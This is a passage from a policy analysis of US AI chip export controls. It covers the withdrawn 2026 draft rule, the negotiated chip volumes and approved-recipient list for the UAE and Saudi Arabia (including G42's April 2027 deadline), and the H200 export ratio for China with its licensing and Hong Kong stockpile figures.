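These steps were generous compared with the 2025 caps. The GB300 is built around the B300 chip, which has a TPP of 54,000. A thousand chips therefore total 54 million TPP, about two years' worth of the old exception for small orders. 200,000 chips total 10.8 billion TPP, which is almost 14 country allocations and more than twice what one national VEU could have had in a country in 2027.

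In other respects the draft was stricter. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German company had faced neither caps nor individual licenses, but under the draft it would have needed permission. The objection about offending allies therefore applied to more countries than before, although the draft would not have publicly ranked any of them below another. The news reports also mentioned no fixed cap for any country. A government that wanted 500,000 chips would have had to negotiate for them, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule it had known how many its companies could expect.

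The effect of the steps would also have depended on whether they applied to single orders or to everything a buyer had accumulated. If they applied to single orders, a company could have avoided the first step by placing several orders of 900 chips each. Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that approval would depend partly on how much computing power each end user was seeking, which suggests that officials meant to consider the buyer's plans as a whole.

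The investment condition had a different purpose from the security guarantees. Investment in American data centers does not protect chips abroad, but it helps keep American computing power growing along with foreign computing power, much as the ratios for universal VEUs would have done. The condition also fits the president's approach to trade. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026), Trump regards chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries.

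### What officials confirmed, and the withdrawal in March

On March 5 the Commerce Department wrote on X that it had successfully promoted exports through agreements in the Middle East and that officials were discussing how to formalize that approach. It also promised not to return to the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. It did not confirm the 1,000-chip or 200,000-chip thresholds, so those figures come only from the news reports.

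White House officials distanced themselves from the draft the same day. One told Axios that it did not reflect what the president had said about export controls, and another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That is hard to believe, because a source familiar with the draft said that it was 129 pages long, was BIS's sixth version, and had already left the Commerce Department, a step that requires the secretary's signature. An industry source speaking to Axios called the draft "diffusion 2.0".

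The interagency review was due to finish on March 12. On March 13 the government's website showed, without explanation, that the department had withdrawn the rule. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. People familiar with the draft had told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome, the same complaint the administration had made about the Biden rule.

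The workload alone would have been a problem, because BIS was already slow to process applications and the draft would have added many of the world's purchases of AI accelerators. The exemptions in the AI Diffusion Rule would at least have spared BIS some of that work.

### Kessler's statement of July 14, 2026

Four months after the draft's withdrawal, Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to defend BIS's budget. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note published a week later, he told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on new rulemaking instead. His prepared testimony did not mention the rule, so he probably said this in answer to a question.

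Reuters' *Regulatory action on chips, AI is coming, Commerce official says* differed slightly, reporting that Kessler confirmed the administration would not "reinstate" the rule. BIS had already rejected the rule in May 2025, but it had promised a replacement in the same announcement, so the decision not to replace it was new. In both accounts, Kessler expected further controls on chips and AI. Six days after the hearing, MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) reported that BIS still planned to issue an export control plan for AI before the end of the year.

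## Negotiated volumes and named recipients in the Gulf

While BIS worked on a general replacement for the caps, the Trump administration negotiated terms directly with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, whose companies wanted very large numbers of chips. It later approved companies there by name. The talks became public in May 2025, the same week BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

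### Half a million chips a year

On May 15, 2025, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a technology partnership, described in the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. It included a 1-gigawatt AI data center as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, which had removed its Huawei equipment to get chips under the Biden administration, would build the campus and run it with American partners. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that the White House and State Department statements did not specify which chips the campus would use.

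The chip numbers came from unnamed sources. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reported on May 13 that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027, though the terms could still change. Two days later, a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025) described a preliminary agreement for the same yearly number, possibly lasting until 2030. According to TrendForce (2025), G42 would get 100,000 chips a year and large American technology companies would share the rest.

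If every chip were a B200, 500,000 a year for three years would come to 54 billion TPP, about 68 times the allocation BIS had planned for each country over the same period. This comparison makes the AI Diffusion Rule look somewhat stricter than it was, because chips for American companies with universal VEU status would not have counted toward the allocation. But those companies' share of the reported volume was 1.2 million chips. To keep that within 7 percent of each company's computing power, they would have needed a combined worldwide total equivalent to at least 17 million B200s.

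The electricity roughly matched the reported chip volume. Heim estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million B200s (Combs 2025, *UAE chip deal*). Five years of imports at 500,000 a year would total the same number, although some of the chips would presumably have gone to other sites.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Trump had visited Saudi Arabia earlier on the same trip. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced that the kingdom would invest $600 billion in the United States. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, agreed with Nvidia to build 500 megawatts of AI data centers over five years, according to Tech Report's *Trump Is the US's New AI Salesman in the Middle East*. At Heim's ratio of power to chips, 500 megawatts would support about 250,000 B200s. Humain still needed export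 licenses to carry out this commercial plan.

### The authorizations of late 2025

The first licenses under the UAE agreement went to American companies with projects there, including Microsoft and Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the licenses were worth tens of billions of dollars and that none of the chips were for G42. The government did not disclose how many chips it had approved, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*.

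On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. This number was official, unlike the figure of half a million chips a year.

At 54,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1.89 billion TPP, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Each company could therefore buy about 2.4 times what BIS had once planned to license to a whole country for three years. The true figure might be twice as high, because Nvidia's GB300 module holds two B300 chips and the department did not explain whether it was counting modules or chips.

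G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the yearly share reported for it in the press in May. The 35,000 figure was a licensed quantity, not a cap, so either company could apply for more.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". People familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg that the agreements included terms against diversion but declined to give details, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

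According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the ambassador confirmed in May 2026, a year after the agreement, that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. If that was the first batch for any recipient under the partnership, the UAE received none of the 500,000 chips reported for 2025 within that year.

### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control arrangements, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

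BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips, so the move did not give Emirati companies in general the same access as companies in other A:5 countries. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The table shows the full list as published in the Federal Register. Everyone on the list can receive AI chips without a license, and some can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception for many military and dual-use goods.

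| Approved recipients | Strategic Trade Authorization? | When the chip approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | No date |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No date |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees. The UAE armed forces can import AI chips without a license, but a private hospital in Dubai needs one.

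BIS set no limit on quantity in the rule, for the country or for any recipient, although it wrote in the summary that the new access should come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", which suggests that officials had thought about chips leaving the American market. Restrictions based on use still apply, so a listed company can't assume that every project is lawful. The November 2026 rule kept the exemption for approved recipients, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

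The exemption saves very little paperwork. BIS expected the whole rule, including the parts on military goods and satellites, to reduce license applications by about 50 a year and save applicants $950 in total. The exemption helps G42 because officials no longer have a chance to delay an order or cut its size.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers, case by case, national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. Applicants for Supplement No. 8 have no detailed checklist of security requirements like the one published for the VEU program, which covered details such as windows and guards.

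BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. Morgan Lewis pointed out that this promise appears only in the preamble and does not authorize any shipment. It seems to add little, because BIS already had a presumption of approval for chip exports to countries like the UAE. BIS gave no reason for the promise, but officials may have wanted to reassure MGX or to signal that its applications should move faster than others.

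### The April 2027 deadline

In the preamble, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42, its cloud division, would have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company means. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) quotes export-control experts as saying that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or BIS might expect G42 to sell a majority stake to an American company or put its most sensitive business under a separate board controlled by Americans. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

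Unlike the preamble, the binding note in Supplement No. 8 does not mention becoming American. Under the note, the approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations, still carried the note in late August. If G42 reincorporated in Delaware the day before the deadline, it would apparently still need BIS to act. A sale to one of the eight listed American companies could work better, because their approval covers subsidiaries and has no end date.

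If G42 missed the deadline, it would go back to needing a license for chips, with a presumption of approval under the policy now in force. But officials could again limit the size of its orders, and G42 would have to plan around their decisions. American companies on the list could still import chips for data centers in the UAE, as long as no unlisted company was also an end user.

EnterpriseAM offered three explanations for the deadline. Washington may want a way out if AI technology reaches China, a concession it can trade when the approval comes up for renewal, or a share of the company. The administration has taken a stake in Intel and obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that gives it special rights. All three explanations could be true, and the rule's text does not favor any of them.

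American ownership would make it easier for the U.S. government to investigate and punish G42, which is a security benefit. It would do less to reduce the risk that the host government changes its alliances, because the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi. It would also hurt G42's business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their own legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally compromise that offer, because American companies must hand over data under a U.S. warrant wherever they store it.

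### G42 under the old caps and the new approvals

G42 could have applied for national VEU status under the AI Diffusion Rule, though BIS might have refused the application. The table compares what that status would have allowed in the UAE with what G42 has since received, either reportedly or officially.

| Arrangement | H100-equivalents for G42 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| National VEU, October–December 2025 | 100,000 | Published rule, never enforced |
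| National VEU, January–March 2026 | 120,000 | Published rule, never enforced |
| National VEU, 2027 | 320,000 | Published rule, never enforced |
| Draft agreement of May 2025, over its lifetime | 1 million to 1.5 million | Unnamed sources |
| Authorization of November 2025 | About 120,000 | Commerce Department |
| Supplement No. 8, July 2026 to April 2027 | No limit | Federal Register |

The November 2025 authorization was for 1.89 billion TPP, almost exactly the VEU cap of 1.899 billion for the following quarter. This may be a coincidence, but by this measure the first official approval for G42 allowed no more computing power than the Biden administration's formula. However, the VEU cap covered every advanced AI chip the company owned in the country, while the authorization covered only new purchases.

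At the reported yearly share, G42 would have received 300,000 chips in three years. If all were B300s, they would equal about 1 million H100s, which is consistent with the range in the press reports. The upper end of that range presumably allows for faster chips in later years. Even the lower end is three times the VEU cap for 2027.

G42 probably lost time by bargaining. If it had been approved as a national VEU in early 2025, it could have had 40,000 H100s by the end of March and 100,000 by December. Instead, it spent most of that year waiting for a license. Since July 2026 its arrangement has formally been better, because it can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. But G42 knows its terms only until April 6, whereas the published VEU caps ran through 2027.

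### Security terms and investment in return for chips

The administration argues that it can get more from a buyer by bargaining than by applying a published formula. Commerce Secretary Lutnick emphasized that American companies would operate the data centers in the UAE and sell American-managed cloud services across the region, as Sun (2025) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in January 2026 that the United States needed trusted partners able to supply gigawatts of power and build on American technology, according to a press release from G42 (2026). Power matters because chips can't be used while a data center in Virginia waits for a grid connection, and Abu Dhabi was offering sites on a scale that few places could match.

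The security terms also go beyond limiting quantity. UAE Perspectives (2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. Negotiators could ask G42 to change the specific practices that worried them, such as buying Chinese equipment. Brad Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" to get its own approvals.

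The United States also released the chips in stages, which is good evidence that it was using its leverage. It first approved American operators, then a fixed number of chips for G42, and only later let G42 import without a license. A formula that increased G42's cap every quarter would have done so without first checking whether the company kept its promises. The timing of the last stage weakens this argument, because BIS removed the limit on quantity about two months after the ambassador confirmed the first delivery, too soon to learn how well a company guards tens of thousands of chips. According to NDTV Profit, some officials in the administration had worried that powerful hardware in the Gulf could end up helping China's military.

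In return, the White House said, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, as quoted in The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*. A full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would therefore require the UAE to support at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. If both sides keep to this, it works much like the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power in the United States.

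The terms may be looser than that. Tom's Hardware described the matching as dollar for dollar, which may not mean equal computing power, since a dollar can buy more of it in one country than in the other. The word "finance" also leaves room, because an Emirati fund that lends money to a campus in Texas may be replacing another lender, in which case the United States gains no extra computing power. The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion in American investment also predates the chip agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) called it "previously committed", so the chips can at most have sped it up.

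The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept asking about the UAE's promise of matching investment and announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed it. But BIS did not make the approvals in Supplement No. 8 depend on that investment. If the UAE fell behind, BIS would have to remove companies from the list or let G42's approval lapse.

### Secret totals and political favor

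Outsiders cannot tell how many AI chips the UAE may receive or has received. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a public dashboard would have shown the total licensed under each country's allocation. The Gulf arrangements have produced one official chip number for each of two companies, a set of licenses of undisclosed size and an exemption with no limit. The published documents do not show whether the reported 500,000 chips a year was a ceiling, a target or an abandoned draft.

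A defender could answer that officials know the numbers even if the public does not, and that publishing a company's orders would help its competitors. This justifies withholding company figures, but not a national total or the security terms. Because those terms are secret too, outsiders have to take the administration's word that they are strict enough to make up for the missing cap.

The arrangements also treat similar buyers differently. G42 and Humain received identical approvals in November 2025, but eight months later only Humain still needed a license. Within the UAE, the exemption favors a company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a member of its royal family. An Emirati company without such connections can apply to join the list, but it cannot know in advance what it would need to qualify.

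One argument for unequal treatment is that equal treatment had not worked well either, as the identical caps for India and Tuvalu showed, and that a government that protects chips better should get more of them. BIS cited the UAE's export-control system and the American export control officer stationed there. But it put at least as much weight on military cooperation, including the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the U.S.-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Being a valuable military ally doesn't make a country good at keeping track of servers. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become a template for other Gulf states and strategic partners, which would reduce the inequality between governments but not between their companies.

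The promise to MGX drew a more pointed objection. MGX had made its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value) issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Warren condemned the decision and called on Lutnick to testify about it. The investment does not prove that anyone did MGX a favor, and the promise has little legal effect. But when officials single out a company without giving a reason, the public has to guess at one. A published formula would have avoided that problem by giving MGX the same cap as any other company with its status.

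Bargaining also makes the chip supply depend on overall relations between the two governments. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-controls lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know how the agreements on investment, security and technology are linked. A dispute over military bases or oil could affect the renewal of G42's approval in April. Lenders to a campus that takes years to build would reasonably prefer a schedule set by regulation, although regulations can change too. Companies that had planned around the AI Diffusion Rule saw the U.S. government abandon it within four months.

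The UAE and the United States depend on each other. EnterpriseAM noted that the UAE is a large investor in American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. These companies would all lose something if Washington stopped the chip exports. The more the UAE invests under the bargain, the more the United States would lose by withholding chips to enforce the security terms.

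## A cap set as a share of U.S. sales: the H200 rule for China

BIS published a formula for China, whereas the Gulf states negotiated their chip numbers in private. A January 2026 rule limits total exports of a chip model to China and Macau to half of what U.S. customers have received. The rule mainly concerns Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with better memory.

### From the H20 to the H200

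In April 2025 the government began requiring a license to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the change, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China.

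By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Beijing barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia stopped producing the H20 in August, according to PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*.

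Trump then considered allowing Blackwell chips, but several senior advisers urged him not to. The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* called the H200 "something of a compromise". On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it and similar chips if the United States received 25 percent of the revenue, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). At about 15,800 TPP, the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power.

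### What an exporter has to show

The new policy took effect on January 15, 2026. Suppose an exporter wants to ship 5,000 H200s to an internet company in Hangzhou. The rule's text, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out these steps:

1. The exporter confirms that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.
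2. The exporter applies to ship the chips from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, would still face a presumption of denial.
3. The exporter certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions, or commits to do so before shipping.
4. BIS and other agencies review the application case by case. They can still refuse it. If the certification is missing, the presumption of denial returns.
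5. After approval, an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

The thresholds closely fit one other product, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS probably chose the numbers to include it. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 TPP, is well above the limit.

The government also collects its 25 percent at the second step. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States before they can go to China, and a tariff that took effect the same day applies when they arrive. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the tariff does not apply to chips imported to support the U.S. technology supply chain. The administration may have thought a tariff would be easier to defend in court than a payment for an export license.

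Besides the 50 percent limit, the exporter has to certify or document the following:

- The sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for the exporter's advanced chips.
- Foundries will not divert to it any capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users.
- No military, weapons or blacklisted user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
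- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers and keeps the site physically secure.
- The exporter has listed all intended cloud customers from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, it will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone undisclosed without permission from BIS.

The law firm Fenwick called the requirements novel because an exporter must show that its sales to China do not reduce the supply available to American customers. Previous chip controls were based on the danger of a sale, regardless of U.S. demand for the same product.

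The foundry condition is potentially the strictest. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so almost any new H200 could have displaced a chip for an American buyer. Nvidia nonetheless restarted H200 production in March 2026. It might have met the condition by using capacity that American customers did not need, but outsiders cannot check that. The condition covers only foundry capacity, not memory. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as the B200, so making H200s for China leaves less memory for B200s.

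### How many H200s the ratio allows

The preamble describes the limit as a share of the product shipped, while the binding text compares total TPP. For a single model such as the H200, the two methods give the same result because every chip has the same TPP. The count runs from the date the chip first went on sale in the United States to the date of the license application.

If customers have received 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, up to 300,000 may go to all buyers in China and Macau combined. If 280,000 have already gone there, a new application can cover at most 20,000.

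The table continues the example as American buyers move to newer chips. The sales figures are invented.

| Date of application | H200s shipped in the United States so far | Total allowed for China and Macau | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 600,000 | 300,000 | |
| July 2026 | 660,000 | 330,000 | 30,000 |
| January 2027 | 680,000 | 340,000 | 10,000 |
| July 2027 | 680,000 | 340,000 | 0 |

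Because the count is cumulative, the allowance levels off but never falls, even if American companies later scrap their H200s. If BIS had compared shipments year by year, the allowance would have dropped to zero once American sales ended.

The cumulative count also does little to protect American buyers. In the first row, Nvidia could send the next 300,000 H200s it makes to China and none to U.S. customers without exceeding the ratio. Only the conditions on delayed orders and foundry capacity would prevent that.

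BIS counts each model separately, identifying it by computing power, memory, link speed and power use. This makes the old strategy of designing a chip for China much less useful, because a new chip sold only there would have no U.S. sales, and its cap, set at half of those sales, would be zero. A manufacturer could still design a weaker chip that stays below the license thresholds.

The same method could produce a sudden jump in the cap if BIS raised the performance limits. Suppose American customers have received 3 million B200s by the time BIS makes that chip eligible. The ratio would immediately allow 1.5 million for China, because all the earlier American sales would count.

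### A moving ratio and a fixed allocation

In the example, 300,000 H200s come to 4.74 billion TPP, six times the 790 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Poland or India for three years. China would have had no allocation under that rule. The comparison shows how far American policy moved in a year, though it is imperfect because Polish companies could have obtained more through VEU status and BIS can refuse a Chinese application that is within the ratio.

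| | Country allocation, 2025 | H200 ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Licensed TPP of all 3A090.a chips together, with some exemptions | Exports of each eligible model separately |
| Size | 790 million TPP | Half of U.S. shipments |
| Change over time | Fixed for three years | Rises with U.S. sales, then levels off |
| Review once it is used up | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
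| Could outsiders track it? | Yes, on a public dashboard | No |

The ratio ties a chip's cap to its U.S. sales, which have little to do with how dangerous the chip would be in China. If BIS had allowed exports of two equally powerful chips to China, the one that sold more in the United States would have had the larger cap.

BIS said the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The ratio guarantees American customers at least twice as many chips of any one model as Chinese customers, and Americans can also buy Blackwells. But the ratio doesn't cover Chinese-made chips or weaker American ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. These cards comply with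 the export rules and had a combined sticker price above $35 billion. Chinese companies can apparently buy as many of them as they like, much as they could once buy H20s.

### Chinese companies outside China

The rule relaxed the policy only for users located in China or Macau. If ByteDance wants 5,000 H200s for a data center in Beijing, BIS reviews the application case by case. If it wants them for its own site in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial because the company is headquartered in China.

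This seems backward, since American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Beijing. BIS gave no reason for the difference, but a good one would be that the ratio counts only exports to China and Macau, so it would not have limited chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere. The tariff and the laboratory test, which depend on the chips passing through the United States, could have applied to Malaysia too, but BIS would have had to write a second limit on quantity.

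### Licenses and a reported limit per customer

BIS was slow to issue licenses at first. In late February 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had a license for a small number of H200s. Huang told reporters that by mid-March the company had licenses and orders for many Chinese customers (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*).

On March 2, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed a second cap, which would limit each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s and count AMD's MI325 chips toward that total. Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they wanted more than twice that number. The article's unnamed sources also described a limit of as many as a million chips for all of China, set earlier in the process.

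BIS has never published a per-customer limit, but later reports suggest that it used one. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, put the maximum at 75,000 chips for each of about ten approved companies. In August, the Financial Times put it at up to 100,000.

Better evidence came in November from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who used a power in ECRA to publish the license records. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved, about a quarter of the requests. The approvals date from December 2025 through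 May 2026, and the committee named four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Alibaba's number equals the reported limit of 75,000, and Tencent's is exactly double. BIS may have applied the limit to Tencent's subsidiaries separately or made an exception. In either case, the limit was not a firm ceiling for a whole corporate group.

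All four buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Former U.S. official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for listed companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which uses the EAR's definition of a military user. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved them. But the overlap is awkward for an administration that promised to sell only to civilian customers. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

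The way BIS granted the licenses also drew criticism. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Stanciuc's summary, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

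In December, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed sales conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter passed on their position in a call with U.S. agencies, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these comments came from the buyers that the safeguards were meant to restrain. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the changes they sought.

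### How China limited its own purchases

Besides an American license, buyers needed separate approval for each H200 purchase from China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency. In January, Chinese authorities gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. The companies then held off, following guidance from Beijing, and by May Nvidia had delivered none. The American safeguards may have contributed to the delay, because Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States could acquire hidden vulnerabilities.

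In July, Kessler testified that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

The first sizable deliveries to the mainland came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. The NDRC wanted most of the remaining chips to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks enough data centers for them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculated that 100,000 H200s would need 125 megawatts for their servers alone, while all of Hong Kong's data centers total about 581 megawatts. A planned cluster that would ease the shortage is not due to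 open until 2029.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. If Kessler's testimony was right, nearly all of them had arrived in less than four months. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so these chips should count toward the ratio even if they are never used. The rule would allow 600,000 only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million.

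Nvidia had probably not been paid for most of this stock. At the roughly $27,000 per chip that Reuters reported, 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That would pay for about 89,000 H200s, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says the figure covers all licensed products of the H200's generation.

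So China's own import restrictions have probably limited H200 sales more than the American ratio has. Beijing let in perhaps a tenth of the chips Washington had approved, although Chinese companies wanted them. By late October, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia ended the limited trade in November. Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive for less than two weeks after Huang resigned, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remained in force, so Nvidia could resume shipments under its licenses if Beijing agreed.

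### Whether selling helps or hurts the American lead

The table lists several estimates of how much computing power the policy could add in China. It treats every chip as an H200 and compares the totals with the allocation of 790 million TPP.

| Volume | Chips | TPP | Country allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the rule, in Saif Khan's estimate | 2 million | 31.6 billion | 40 |
| Reported upper bound for China | 1 million | 15.8 billion | 20 |
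| Approved through May 2026 | 879,868 | 13.9 billion | 18 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 9.5 billion | 12 |
| Nvidia's sales, August–October 2026 | up to about 89,000 | 1.4 billion | 1.8 |

Khan, who directed technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, compared 2 million chips to all the computing power that a typical leading American AI company owned in January 2026 (*US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, The Korea Herald). A 50 percent ratio allows 2 million chips only if American customers received about 4 million eligible chips, so Khan presumably included models besides the H200. If the estimate is right, the ratio would have prevented BIS from approving all 3.4 million chips that exporters requested.

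China's Huawei can make about 750,000 AI chips in 2026, according to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting that quotes the founder of DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. If the number is right, the U.S. approved the sale of more H200s to China in six months than Huawei can make AI chips in the whole year, and the H200 is the better chip.

The administration defends the sales by arguing that a ban would create business for Huawei. David Sacks and others argued that access to American chips discourages Chinese competitors from working harder to catch up. Huang made the same case to Congress in December 2026, saying the United States should not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits. A capped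 sale of an older chip fits this position fairly well, because it keeps Chinese engineers using Nvidia's software while American companies have faster chips.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to this argument in January, writing that China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does and that selling to it in the meantime only gives it "a big boost". As in the debate over the AI Diffusion Rule, each company's position suits its business.

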